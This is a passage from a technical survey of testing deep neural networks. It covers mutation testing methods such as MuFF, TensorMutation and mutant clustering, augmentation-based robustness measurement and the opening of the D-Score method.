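The 6% in the control is close to what a threshold of 0.05 allows, which is about one false alarm in 20, although Tambon and colleagues treat it as a sign that the test is unreliable. The result in the middle of the table is more worrying. With 9.29% of the data deleted, two testers who each trained their own networks would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even with the same code, data and test set.

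They therefore propose reporting how likely a kill is, instead of a yes or no. Each comparison is like tossing a coin that lands on "killed" with an unknown probability π. Before any comparison, every value of π from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. After N comparisons with k kills, Bayes' rule gives a curve that shows how plausible each value of π has become:

π ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k)

With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, the distribution is Beta(46, 56). Its mean is 0.45, and 95% of its area lies between about 0.36 and 0.55.

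That range is too narrow if all 100 comparisons reuse the same pool of trained networks. A tester could run a million comparisons on one pool and get an extremely narrow curve without learning anything about networks outside it. Tambon and colleagues address this with Bayes bagging. They make many new pools by drawing networks at random from the original one, compute a curve for each, and average the curves. The averaged curve reflects the uncertainty from training only a limited number of networks.

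Some mutants behave randomly even after training. In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mutate robots' object detectors by leaving dropout on while the robot is working. The dropout rate sets the strength of the mutation, and the mutant's output may vary between runs on the same image. They run each mutant repeatedly and count it as killed if, on at least one image, it misses objects or reports extra ones more often than chance would explain.

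### Resistance and realism

Killing a mutant is more informative if the mutant is hard to kill and resembles a real fault. Ahmed and Makedonski measure both properties, starting from a killing probability for each input. They train the original and the mutant five times each and pair each trained original with a trained mutant. If the original is right about an input and the mutant is wrong in three of the five pairs, that input's killing probability is 0.6.

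Realism compares these probabilities with those of a real fault in the same program:

| Killing probability | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Real fault | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Larger of the two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

The realism of this mutant is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. It would be 1 if the mutant and the fault had identical killing probabilities, and 0 if no input exposed both. A high value means the two fail on the same inputs, but not necessarily for the same reason.

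Resistance has two factors:

resistance = (1 − the mutant's average killing probability) × (1 − how readily the inputs that kill it also kill other mutants)

The mutant in the table has an average killing probability of 1.0/3, or 0.33. Suppose that across all mutants the three inputs have average killing probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting these by how strongly each input kills this mutant gives (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.38. Its resistance is (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.38), or about 0.41.

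A mutant that no input kills gets a resistance of 0, which keeps fully equivalent mutants from ranking as the best. Near-equivalent mutants can still rank highly. If one obscure input out of a thousand kills a mutant in one training run out of five, the mutant's resistance will be close to 1, although retraining alone could have caused the error. Such a mutant would normally have low realism, so it is a good idea to use both measures.

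Ahmed and Makedonski applied DeepCrime's operators to corrected versions of programs from four collections of real faults. They used the faults they could reproduce: 19 from CleanML, 25 from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize and 24 from defect4ML. For most operators, the middle half of the mutants had a resistance between roughly 0.50 and 0.75. Realism was much lower, with medians typically between 0.15 and 0.30, though a few mutants came close to 1. Resistant mutants were not consistently more or less realistic.

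No operator was good at every setting, so Ahmed and Makedonski selected groups of similar settings instead of whole operators. Using the first three collections, they kept a group if at least a quarter of its mutants reached the median for both resistance and realism, which left 51 of 123 groups. They then tried the selection on defect4ML, where it reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. Median resistance and realism hardly changed, and the share of mutants that were good on both measures rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

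The selection removes 55.6% of the mutants, but it is only slightly better than chance at picking good ones. Deleting the same percentage at random would have kept the share of good mutants at about 22.1%. The number of good mutants fell from roughly 1,090 to 580. This loss is acceptable for a tester who needs a smaller sample of the same quality, but not for one who wants to keep every informative mutant.

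### Choosing the strength and the number of mutants

The results of Tambon and colleagues show that how well a mutant distinguishes good test sets from poor ones depends heavily on the strength of the mutation. Deleting 3% of the training data produced a mutant that mostly survived, and deleting 31% produced one that always died, so neither helps much to tell the test sets apart.

A fixed percentage doesn't solve the problem, because operators apply it to different things. Ma and colleagues changed 1% of the training data with some operators and 1% of the weights or neurons with others. The mutants made before training gave lower mutation scores than those made after training on one digit classifier, but higher scores on another.

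Kim and colleagues' tool, MuFF, searches for a suitable strength instead. Its operators are also gentler than earlier ones. Inverting a neuron is a drastic change, and even Gaussian fuzzing can flip the sign of a weight if the random amount is large enough. MuFF's operators only shrink weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − λ)

The weight inhibitor shrinks randomly chosen weights throughout the network, and the neuron inhibitor shrinks the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. Both shrink each chosen weight by a fraction λ, so if λ is 0.25, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6. MuFF starts with λ at 0.5. If the training data kill the mutant, MuFF saves it and tries 0.25, and if the mutant survives, MuFF tries 0.75. It keeps halving the range of λ until the range is narrower than 0.0005, when the mutants are only just killable.

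MuFF also decides how many copies of each mutant to make. It begins with 20 trained originals, mutates each one, and checks the relative standard error of the mutants' accuracy:

relative standard error = (standard deviation ÷ √number of copies) ÷ average accuracy

If the copies average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 25 points, the relative standard error is 7.0% with 20 copies and 4.9% with 40. MuFF requires an error below 5%, so it would make a second batch of 20. If the error is still too high with 100 copies, it tries a weaker mutation.

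Kim and colleagues tested MuFF on networks that recognise digits, identify speakers, estimate the direction of a person's gaze and steer a simulated car. Its operators needed 20 to 29 copies on average, compared with 25 to 98 for weight shuffling. Averaged over the four networks, MuFF's mutants were 60 percentage points more sensitive than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points more sensitive than DeepCrime's. Kim and colleagues had searched for a good strength for DeepMutation++'s operators in the same way, so MuFF's gentler operators probably explain much of the 60-point gap. On the gaze network, MuFF's sensitivity was 29%, barely higher than DeepCrime's 26%.

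MuFF's high sensitivity does not show that its mutants are realistic. Kim and colleagues compared the mutants' patterns of neuron activity and found that MuFF's were clearly different from those of DeepCrime's mutants, which imitate documented faults. MuFF is therefore well suited to ranking test sets, but less so to predicting which real faults they would catch.

The number of retrainings limits what a tester can learn from pre-training mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski used five, so an estimated killing probability can only be a multiple of 0.2. An input that kills a mutant in 20% of training runs would show no kills in about a third of such experiments (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five runs are reasonable for averages over thousands of mutants and inputs, but they give little information about any one input.

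### What mutation testing costs

Retraining is the largest expense. The 123-hour analysis in Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' trial used DeepCrime on a single LeNet-5, a small digit classifier dating from the 1990s. Kim and colleagues timed the making of one mutant on their four networks:

| Tool | Digit classifier | Car-steering network | Average of all four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++ | 13 seconds | 44 seconds | 23 seconds |
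| MuFF | 3.4 minutes | 12 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| DeepCrime | 20 minutes | 11 hours | 5.7 hours |

MuFF is about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime on average, but only 6 times as fast on the digit classifier, which trains quickly. MuFF is 15 times slower than DeepMutation++, which does not check whether its mutants are stable or killable.

Running the mutants takes time as well. Ahmed and Makedonski cite an experiment in which researchers ran nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks on 10,000 test inputs each. The 50 million runs took about three weeks on a high-performance server.

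### Running fewer mutants, or less of each one

Several methods reduce the computation needed to run mutants. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) tests two of them. Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group together, so there are fewer mutants to make. Mutant clustering mutates neurons one at a time, groups mutants with similar changes in similar places, then tests one mutant from each group and assigns its result to the rest.

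Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, group mutants by behaviour instead of location. They run every mutant on a small sample of test images and record its score for each class. Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into waves of different frequencies, turns each list of scores into a compact signature. They then group mutants with similar signatures and run only one from each group on the full test set.

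*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents Mure, a tool that avoids recomputing the layers before a mutation. If a mutation affects only layer 7 of a ten-layer network, the first six layers produce the same outputs as in the original. Mure stores those outputs once and runs only layers 7 to 10 of each such mutant.

| Method | Networks | Average time or computation saved | Average error in the mutation score |
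|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering | 8 | 69.77% | Scores 26.84% too high |
| Mutant clustering by location | 8 | 35.31% | 1.96% |
| Mutant clustering by Fourier signature | 10 | 28.38% | 0.72% |
| Memoization | 15 | 44.54% | None |

Neuron clustering inflates scores because mutating several neurons at once is a stronger mutation and kills more classes, so it doesn't suit anyone who needs an accurate score. The 1.96% average error for mutant clustering understates the typical error in a single run, because Lyons and Ghanbari averaged errors in both directions, which they note partly cancelled out.

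The Fourier method had a much smaller error than simpler shortcuts. Testing randomly selected mutants was 1.28 times as fast but had nearly 12 times the error, and testing on randomly selected images was 2.91 times as fast but had 114 times the error. When Ghanbari and Tavakkol left out the Fourier step and grouped mutants directly by their outputs, the error rose 24-fold.

Memoization is the only one of these methods that never changes the score. Ghanbari and colleagues proved that it gives the same results as running every mutant in full. It saves less when mutations reach the early layers, which is more likely when a larger share of neurons is mutated, but it still saved over 20% with 5% of neurons mutated. In their comparison, the Fourier method (63.59%) and testing only on images near the decision boundary (88.97%) saved more, but both introduced errors. The Fourier method saved more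 than twice as much as it had in the 2025 experiments, so these percentages depend heavily on the networks and on how savings are measured.

None of these methods reduces the computation needed for retraining. Memoization also helps little with pre-training mutants, because retraining usually changes the weights in every layer and leaves nothing to reuse.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

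Ahmed and colleagues designed TensorMutation to avoid retraining. Given a trained network and an instruction such as "halve the learning rate", a second network predicts how much that pre-training mutation would change each weight, and TensorMutation adds the predicted changes to the weights. To train the second network, Ahmed and colleagues made 25,252 pairs of an original network and its DeepCrime mutant, from 71 programs and 11 operators, and used the 19,161 pairs from 55 of those programs.

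Ahmed and colleagues tested TensorMutation on 12 real faults, using the same measure of realism as Ahmed and Makedonski. As a control, they changed the weights by the same overall amount but in random directions.

| Source of mutants | Median realism |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Random changes, used as a control, were about twice as realistic as DeepMutation++'s mutants, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from choosing a suitable size for the change. TensorMutation's predicted directions may also help, but 12 faults were too few to confirm this.

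The evidence that it learned something about direction is firmer. On nine programs not seen in training, its predicted changes had a median cosine similarity of 0.227 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An otherwise identical version, trained to match only the mutants' behaviour and not their weights, reached 0.080 and did worse on all nine programs. The predictions were still far from exact, with a median error of 1.03 on a scale where predicting no change gives 1.

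TensorMutation therefore produces mutants at least roughly as realistic as DeepCrime's without retraining for each one, but it does not closely reproduce particular DeepCrime mutants. So far it works only on multilayer perceptrons, a simple design in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the largest in the study had about 670,000 connections. Building its collection of examples also required thousands of training runs, so the more networks people test with it, the more training it saves overall.

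## Choosing augmentations that make a fair test

Augmentation testing needs no retraining, so it avoids the largest cost of mutation testing. The hard part is choosing the alterations. Strong enough alterations will make any classifier fail, while alterations that a classifier met in training can make a fragile one look robust. A fair test has five steps, and the tester should finish the first four before seeing any results:

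1. List the changes that inputs are likely to undergo in use.
2. Choose a transformation that imitates each change, and a range of strengths.
3. Check that the altered inputs keep their correct labels.
4. Fix the sampling rule, meaning how many altered copies of each input to make and how to pick their settings.
5. Run the unchanged model on the original inputs and on every altered copy.

### Which changes, and how strong

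Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, start from what can go wrong when someone takes or processes an image. Their test case is a network that looks for breast cancer in small microscope images of tissue. They chose eight alterations, each with a plausible cause and a range:

| Alteration | Possible cause | Range |
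|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift, vertical shift | Careless placement of the slide | Up to 4 pixels either way |
| Rotation | Careless placement of the slide | Up to 180° either way |
| Brightness | Differences between microscopes | −50% to +50% |
| Zoom | The user's choice of setting | 100% to 200% |
| Gaussian noise | Mishandling of the slide, such as too much dye | Variance of 0 to 200 |
| Blur | A small movement that spoils the focus | Radius of 0 to 2 |
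| JPEG compression | Transfer of the file in a compressed format | Level of 0 to 100 |

In a fair test, an artificial alteration should look like the real one. When a microscope slide moves, a neighbouring strip of tissue comes into view, so a shifted test image should not have a black border. Otherwise, the test may measure the network's reaction to the border. The same concern applies to padding, the alteration used in D-Score.

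Many researchers use a ready-made list instead. ImageNet-C has 15 main corruptions, each at five strengths, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Using the same list makes results comparable between papers, but fog and snow are irrelevant to a microscope. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a way to tailor such a list. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of an application and a menu of corruptions, asked it ten times which were relevant, and kept those that appeared in most of the answers. They did this for six applications and compared the choices with short lists of obviously relevant and clearly implausible corruptions. That comparison can catch absurd choices, but a log of faults from the real system would be better evidence of what to test.

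The range of strengths should include weak settings. Saxena and colleagues tested 42 of their alterations at three strengths each. On MMBench, a benchmark of questions about pictures, most alterations at the lowest strength lowered a vision-language model's score by one percentage point or less, but the worst lowered one model's score by 10.8 points. A tester who tried only a few mild alterations could easily have missed that one.

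### Checking that the label survives

If 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 of each, were turned upside down, a perfect reader would call the sixes nines and the nines sixes, and a test that kept the old labels would mark all 200 answers wrong. The 300 threes, fours and sevens would no longer be proper digits, so they would have no right answer. A perfect reader would therefore score at most 80%. Rotating the digits by 10° would cause almost none of these problems, so the range of a transformation matters as much as the kind. The task matters too. Tissue on a microscope slide has no right way up, so Arcaini and colleagues could safely rotate it by 180°.

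For a model that answers questions, whether the label is still correct after an alteration also depends on the question. Saxena and colleagues found that flipping images top to bottom reduced accuracy on MMBench more than did 39 of their 42 graded alterations at full strength. Inverting the colours reduced it by 10.1 points. They conclude that the models depend strongly on things being the usual way up. That is plausible, but a flip also changes the right answer to "Which object is on top?", and inverting the colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" A fair test would leave out such questions or correct their labels.

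Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated images no longer match their original labels. They ran five tools that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong, using handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Two people out of a group of 220 judged each image, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed. People judged most of the images valid, meaning that they belonged to the right domain, but on average only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original label. One tool, Sinvad, made house numbers that people considered valid 90% of the time, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. In the other 91%, the digit had changed, so the classifier was not wrong to stop predicting the original label.

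Ordinary blurring or rotation would probably make fewer labels wrong than these tools do. The tools keep searching until the classifier's answer changes, which can happen because the digit itself has changed. The results also varied greatly between tools and datasets. DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, preserved 99% of labels on handwritten digits but only 50% on house numbers.

Automatic checks are of limited help. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators, which learn to reconstruct images from the training set and reject any new image that they reconstruct badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they wrongly rejected nearly two thirds of one tool's handwritten digits, largely because the backgrounds were no longer pure black. *DeepEvolution* (2019) uses a simpler check that rejects an altered image if its structural similarity to the original, based on brightness,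 contrast and structure, falls below a threshold. Neither type of check tests whether the label is still correct. A validator would accept a 6 that has become a normal 9, and the similarity check could accept a 3 that a short extra stroke has turned into an 8, because most of the image is unchanged.

People therefore need to look at some of the altered images. Li and colleagues did this for LAION-C, their set of six artificial distortions. They removed photographs that fitted more than one of their 16 categories, then showed 19 people distorted images for up to 2.5 seconds each and asked them to choose a category, which gave 11,400 answers. As a second check, the researchers trained a large network on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on images rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in stickers. This shows that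 the distorted images still contained enough information to identify many of the objects, although a network may use features that people don't.

A small project can run a simpler version in which two people label a random sample of images at the strongest setting, without seeing the originals. If they recover the original label for only 95% of the images, a 5-point drop in the model's accuracy at that setting may come entirely from images that no longer match their labels, and the tester should reduce the strength.

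### Three ways to score the same answers

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all altered copies. For standard corruption sets, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) defines it as

average accuracy = E over corruptions c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where f is the classifier, x an image, y its label and E the average. With 19 corruptions at five strengths, each image has 95 altered copies, and all of them count equally. Equal weights suit a general comparison. For a particular application, it makes more sense to weight each change by how often it occurs.

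Scoring each input by its worst result is stricter, because an input counts as correct only if the model classifies every altered copy of it correctly. A third option is to report accuracy at each strength, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models both classify five upright pictures correctly, and a tester then rotates each picture by four angles:

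| Correct answers | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | Average accuracy | Pictures correct at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 75% | 0% |

Model A always fails on the same two pictures, while model B handles every picture up to 30° and none at 40°. B has the higher average accuracy, but A does better when each input is scored by its worst result. The curve of accuracy against angle shows why, and it is the most useful of the three measures for choosing between the models. B is the better choice if the camera never tilts by more than 30°, but not if it often tilts by 40°, where B fails on every picture.

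The worst result per input also depends on how many copies the tester tries. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a "worst-of-k" search, which tries k random rotations and shifts of an image and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Suppose a model has a 0.95 probability of classifying each random copy correctly, independently of the others. It then has a 60% chance of getting all the copies right if there are 10, and an 8% chance if there are 50. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of copies, drawn in the same way.

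Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seed for each image, so the same image and augmentation strength always gave the same altered copy. This matters when two models have similar scores, because one might otherwise get easier copies by luck.

They also measured each model's accuracy with no image at all, since some questions are answerable from the text alone. Without images, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell by 48.2 points on MMBench but by only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark that depends more on reasoning. The most harmful alteration removed about 55% of the image's benefit on MMBench (a drop of 26.3 points) and all of it on MMMU-Pro (7.4 points), so the smaller drop on MMMU-Pro does not show that the model was more robust there.

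### Robustness as a share of a range

Arcaini and colleagues turn the curve into a single number by asking how much of the range the network can handle. The tester sets the lowest acceptable accuracy and measures accuracy at evenly spaced strengths:

robustness = strengths with acceptable accuracy ÷ all strengths tested

In the example with two models, a threshold of 80% gives A a robustness of 0% and B 75%. With a threshold of 50%, A scores 100% and B still scores 75%. Because the threshold can change which model ranks higher, it should come from the application. The range also affects the score. A network that meets the threshold only up to a blur radius of 1 scores 100% over a range of 0 to 1, but 50% over a range of 0 to 2.

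The breast cancer network correctly classified 86.46% of unaltered images, and Arcaini and colleagues set the threshold at 80%. They tested about 40 strengths of each alteration. The network's robustness was 100% to rotation, zoom and both kinds of shift, 88% to compression, 63% to blur, 20% to noise and 17% to brightness. The average was 73%, but the separate figures are much more useful to a hospital. For example, a hospital that uses several microscopes should worry about brightness.

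An accuracy of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 72% of the images in the collection were benign, and a program that always answered "benign" would be right that often. The share of cancers the network finds would be a better measure for a cancer test, and Arcaini and colleagues note that their definition works with such measures too.

Testing at evenly spaced strengths can miss a dip in accuracy. In *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues give an artificial example in which accuracy is acceptable at all ten tested strengths but falls below the threshold between those strengths, so the measured robustness is 100% when the true value is around 50%. Testing many more strengths would solve this, but with 1,000 strengths, 1,000 images and a tenth of a second per alteration, the test takes about 28 hours.

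Their method, ASAP, concentrates on strengths where the curve might cross the threshold:

1. Measure accuracy at both ends of the range.
2. Assume that the curve between two measured points lies between two parabolas, one bending up and one bending down, whose curvature the tester chooses.
3. If either parabola crosses the threshold, measure accuracy at the midpoint and repeat the procedure on each half.
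4. Stop when no crossing is possible or the points are very close together.

Arcaini and colleagues compared ASAP with a reference that used 1,024 evenly spaced strengths. For noise on the breast cancer images, ASAP tested 56 strengths in 39 minutes, while the reference took nearly 12 hours. ASAP estimated robustness at 43.3%, compared with the reference value of 43.8%. Over seven alterations on each of two image collections, its largest error was 1.7 percentage points. A similar number of evenly spaced strengths did almost as well, except in one case where the error was 6.2 points. Much of ASAP's value therefore comes from determining how many strengths to test. Its accuracy also depends on the assumed curvature, because it could still miss a dip in the curve that is narrower than the parabolas allow.

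The breast cancer network's robustness to brightness was 17% in the first paper and 57% in the second, although both used the same threshold and nominally the same range of −50% to +50%. The number of strengths cannot explain such a large gap. One possible cause is that the software changed brightness differently, so testers should publish the code for each alteration along with its range.

### Which inputs fail

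An average over a whole test set can hide the images that a network misclassifies under almost any change. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) measured robustness one image at a time. For each image, they made a set of altered copies, or "neighbours", each rotated by a random angle of up to 30° either way and shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of the original and its neighbours that the network classifies correctly. If the network gets the original and 40 of 50 neighbours right, the neighbour accuracy is 41/51, or about 80%.

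They trained three network designs on each of three image collections:

| Images | Accuracy on originals | Average neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 89.0% to 90.6% | 68.5% to 75.5% |
| House numbers | 94.5% to 95.3% | 78.1% to 81% |
| Clothing | 93.4% to 93.6% | 61.1% to 64.2% |

The losses were very uneven across images. For CIFAR-10, 42% of test images had a neighbour accuracy below 75%, and 20% were below 50%. One network classified an upright photograph of a bird correctly, but classified it as an aeroplane when rotated to 6°, a cat at 24° and a dog at −9°. It classified another bird correctly at all four angles.

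Zhong and colleagues found that the weak images lay near the boundaries between classes. Using the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer, they divided each image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other centre. For one house-number network, this ratio averaged 1.05 for images with a neighbour accuracy below 50% and 0.29 for the rest. A typical weak image was slightly closer to the centre of another class than to its own. Inputs that kill many mutants may often be these weak ones, as in DeepMutation++'s test on film reviews, but Zhong and colleagues did not mutate their networks.

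Weakness also seems to depend partly on the image. For 76% of the clothing images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks. Some of these images may be hard to recognise once rotated, although Zhong and colleagues assumed that every altered copy kept its label.

Two detectors warn users about weak inputs. One reads the network's internal outputs, and the other makes 15 altered copies of an input and checks how much the network's answers agree. A detector's F1 score is high only if it catches most weak inputs and raises few false alarms. With weak inputs defined as those below 75%, the average F1 scores were 76.9% for the first detector and 96.5% for the second. The second score is less surprising because that detector samples the same kind of copies that define a weak input.

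The network's own confidence was a poor substitute for the detector that uses its internal outputs. On one network that classifies clothing images, low confidence correctly flagged 428 weak images, while the detector found 6,034. A higher confidence cutoff would have caught more, but with more false alarms.

The problem also occurs with simulated weather and in networks that predict steering angles. Zhong and colleagues added rain and fog to scenes from a driving simulator and counted a steering angle as correct if it was within a set tolerance. For one steering network, 45.8% of the scenes it handled correctly in clear weather had a neighbour accuracy below 75%.

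### When training and test transformations overlap

The most common way to get a misleadingly good result is to test with transformations that were also used in training. Arcaini and colleagues retrained their breast cancer network on images with the same eight alterations used in the test, and its average robustness rose from 73% to 95%. When they trained only on the four alterations that had caused problems, the average rose to 97%, but robustness to rotation, which they had left out, fell from 100% to 93%. Either network might suit a hospital that expects exactly these alterations, but the scores don't show that it would be robust to others, such as those caused by a scratched lens.

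Removing the test transformations from training may not be enough to make a test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on various augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Augmentations that changed colours didn't help, but geometric ones such as shifts helped a lot. The researchers had overlaid several shifted copies of each picture, which looks much like blur.

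They measured this kind of similarity in three steps:

1. Feed original and altered images into a network trained without special augmentations, and record the outputs of its last hidden layer.
2. Average the change that a transformation causes over many images, which represents the transformation as a point in space.
3. Draw many samples of the training augmentation and find the distance from the test corruption to the closest one.

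The closest sample matters more than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise (isolated bright and dark pixels) into the training images, the network's error on that noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

They then compared 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

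To see how far the benefits extend, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted it to be about equally hard for a network with standard training. These are the error rates for several training methods:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
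| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points, then 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points, then 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points, then 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which blends differently altered copies of each image, looked equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new benchmark was probably not harder in general.

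Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate test set of transformations that differ from those used in development. Researchers still follow this advice unevenly, although *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant route to corruption robustness. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the standard corruptions and the dissimilar ones. In *BIRD* (2025), researchers trained teacher networks on 15 corruptions, transferred their robustness to other networks, and tested those on four held-out corruptions. The held-out set includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are similar to the Gaussian noise and defocus blur used to train the teachers. The test therefore measures transfer to similar corruptions, which is easier than transfer to unfamiliar ones.

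For models trained on images from the web, nobody can list all the transformations in the training data. Li and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between image sets to compare LAION, a huge web collection, with the benchmarks ImageNet-C and LAION-C. The distance was about 40 to ImageNet-C and 70 to LAION-C. Many of the 58 models they tested had similar, high scores on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C.

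Their extra training run also shows how much overlap between training and test distortions can raise accuracy. Before it, the network correctly classified 51.2% of images broken into bent vertical lines. After training on the six distortions, it correctly classified 93.6%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Someone who saw only the 93.6% score might conclude that the network was highly robust in general.

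Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, give a good example of how to check for overlap. They tested systems that inspect products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Each test image stayed unaltered, became darker or had its contents shrunk by a zoom-out, with the condition and strength chosen at random. They measured AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen faulty product a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. They trained their own system with and without brightness and zoom-out augmentation:

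| System | Clean images | Mixed test images |
|---|---|---|
| Their system, full training | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Their system, no brightness or zoom-out in training | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |

When the training augmentations no longer overlapped with the test alterations, Efe and Temizel's system lost less than 2 points on either kind of test, so training on the test alterations themselves explains little of its lead. Training on similar alterations might still have helped. The other two systems did better on clean images but much worse on mixed ones. Efe and Temizel suggest this is because those systems compare each image with normal examples taken under one lighting and camera position. They make no claim about real changes of lighting or camera, since software produced all the alterations.

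If a car will drive in fog, its developers should train and test its model on fog, so overlap between training and test augmentations is not a fault in the model. The tester only needs to report the fog results separately from results on changes the model wasn't trained on.

### Robustness to one change need not carry over

A model that handles accidental changes may still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered on purpose to cause an error. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) examined five training augmentations that earlier studies had credited with reducing this weakness. Those studies had always combined these new methods with classical augmentations, so it was unclear which had helped.

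Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trained networks with each method alone and in combination with classical rotations, flips and colour changes. They varied the share of augmented training images from 10% to 100% and repeated each run three times, using CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Then they attacked the networks with tiny changes, in one version altering each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. Compared with no augmentation, the results were:

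| Training augmentation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | Slightly worse | Much worse |
| Manifold MixUp (blends the network's internal outputs) | Much better | Much worse |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | Much better | Much worse |
| CutOut (removes part of the image) | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
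| Images from a generative model | Much worse | About the same |
| Classical augmentations | Much better | Much better |

Each new method improved robustness when combined with classical augmentations, but usually by less than the classical ones did alone. CutMix makes a network more accurate on ordinary images but easier to attack. When MixUp or CutMix was used alone, robustness fell further as the share of augmented images rose.

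Arcaini and colleagues also measured the breast cancer network's vulnerability to deliberate attack on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the attack succeeded on more images or needed changes that were less visible. Training on all eight alterations made the network more robust to them but raised its vulnerability from 0.38 to 0.64. Training on only the four troublesome alterations left vulnerability almost unchanged at 0.39. These results are weak evidence of a general pattern because they cover only three networks and one kind of attack, but they show that a good score on accidental changes such as blur and brightness cannot replace a test against deliberate attacks.

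## Combining both tests in one score: D-Score

Testers usually report mutation results and augmentation results separately. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) combined them in *D-Score*, a single number for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are a common kind of image classifier. They define robustness narrowly, as a CNN's ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. They argued that an ordinary mutation score does not explain what is wrong with a poor test set, so their method records where in the picture each change has its effect.

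D-Score runs mutants on the original images and the original model on altered images. It never runs mutants on altered images, so it is not a crossed design.

### Silencing one region of the network

A convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The resulting grid of responses, called a feature map, keeps the picture's layout, so the map's top left corner mostly reflects the top left corner of the picture.

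Zhang and colleagues divide every feature map into an n × n grid of regions. To make a mutant, they set the responses in one region to zero in all the convolutional layers at once. A 3 × 3 grid therefore gives nine post-training mutants. MuNN and DeepMutation also have operators that silence neurons, but these usually pick the neurons at random.

They then measure how much accuracy each mutant loses. If A is the original model's accuracy on the test set and Mᵢ is its accuracy with region i silenced, the feature share of region i is

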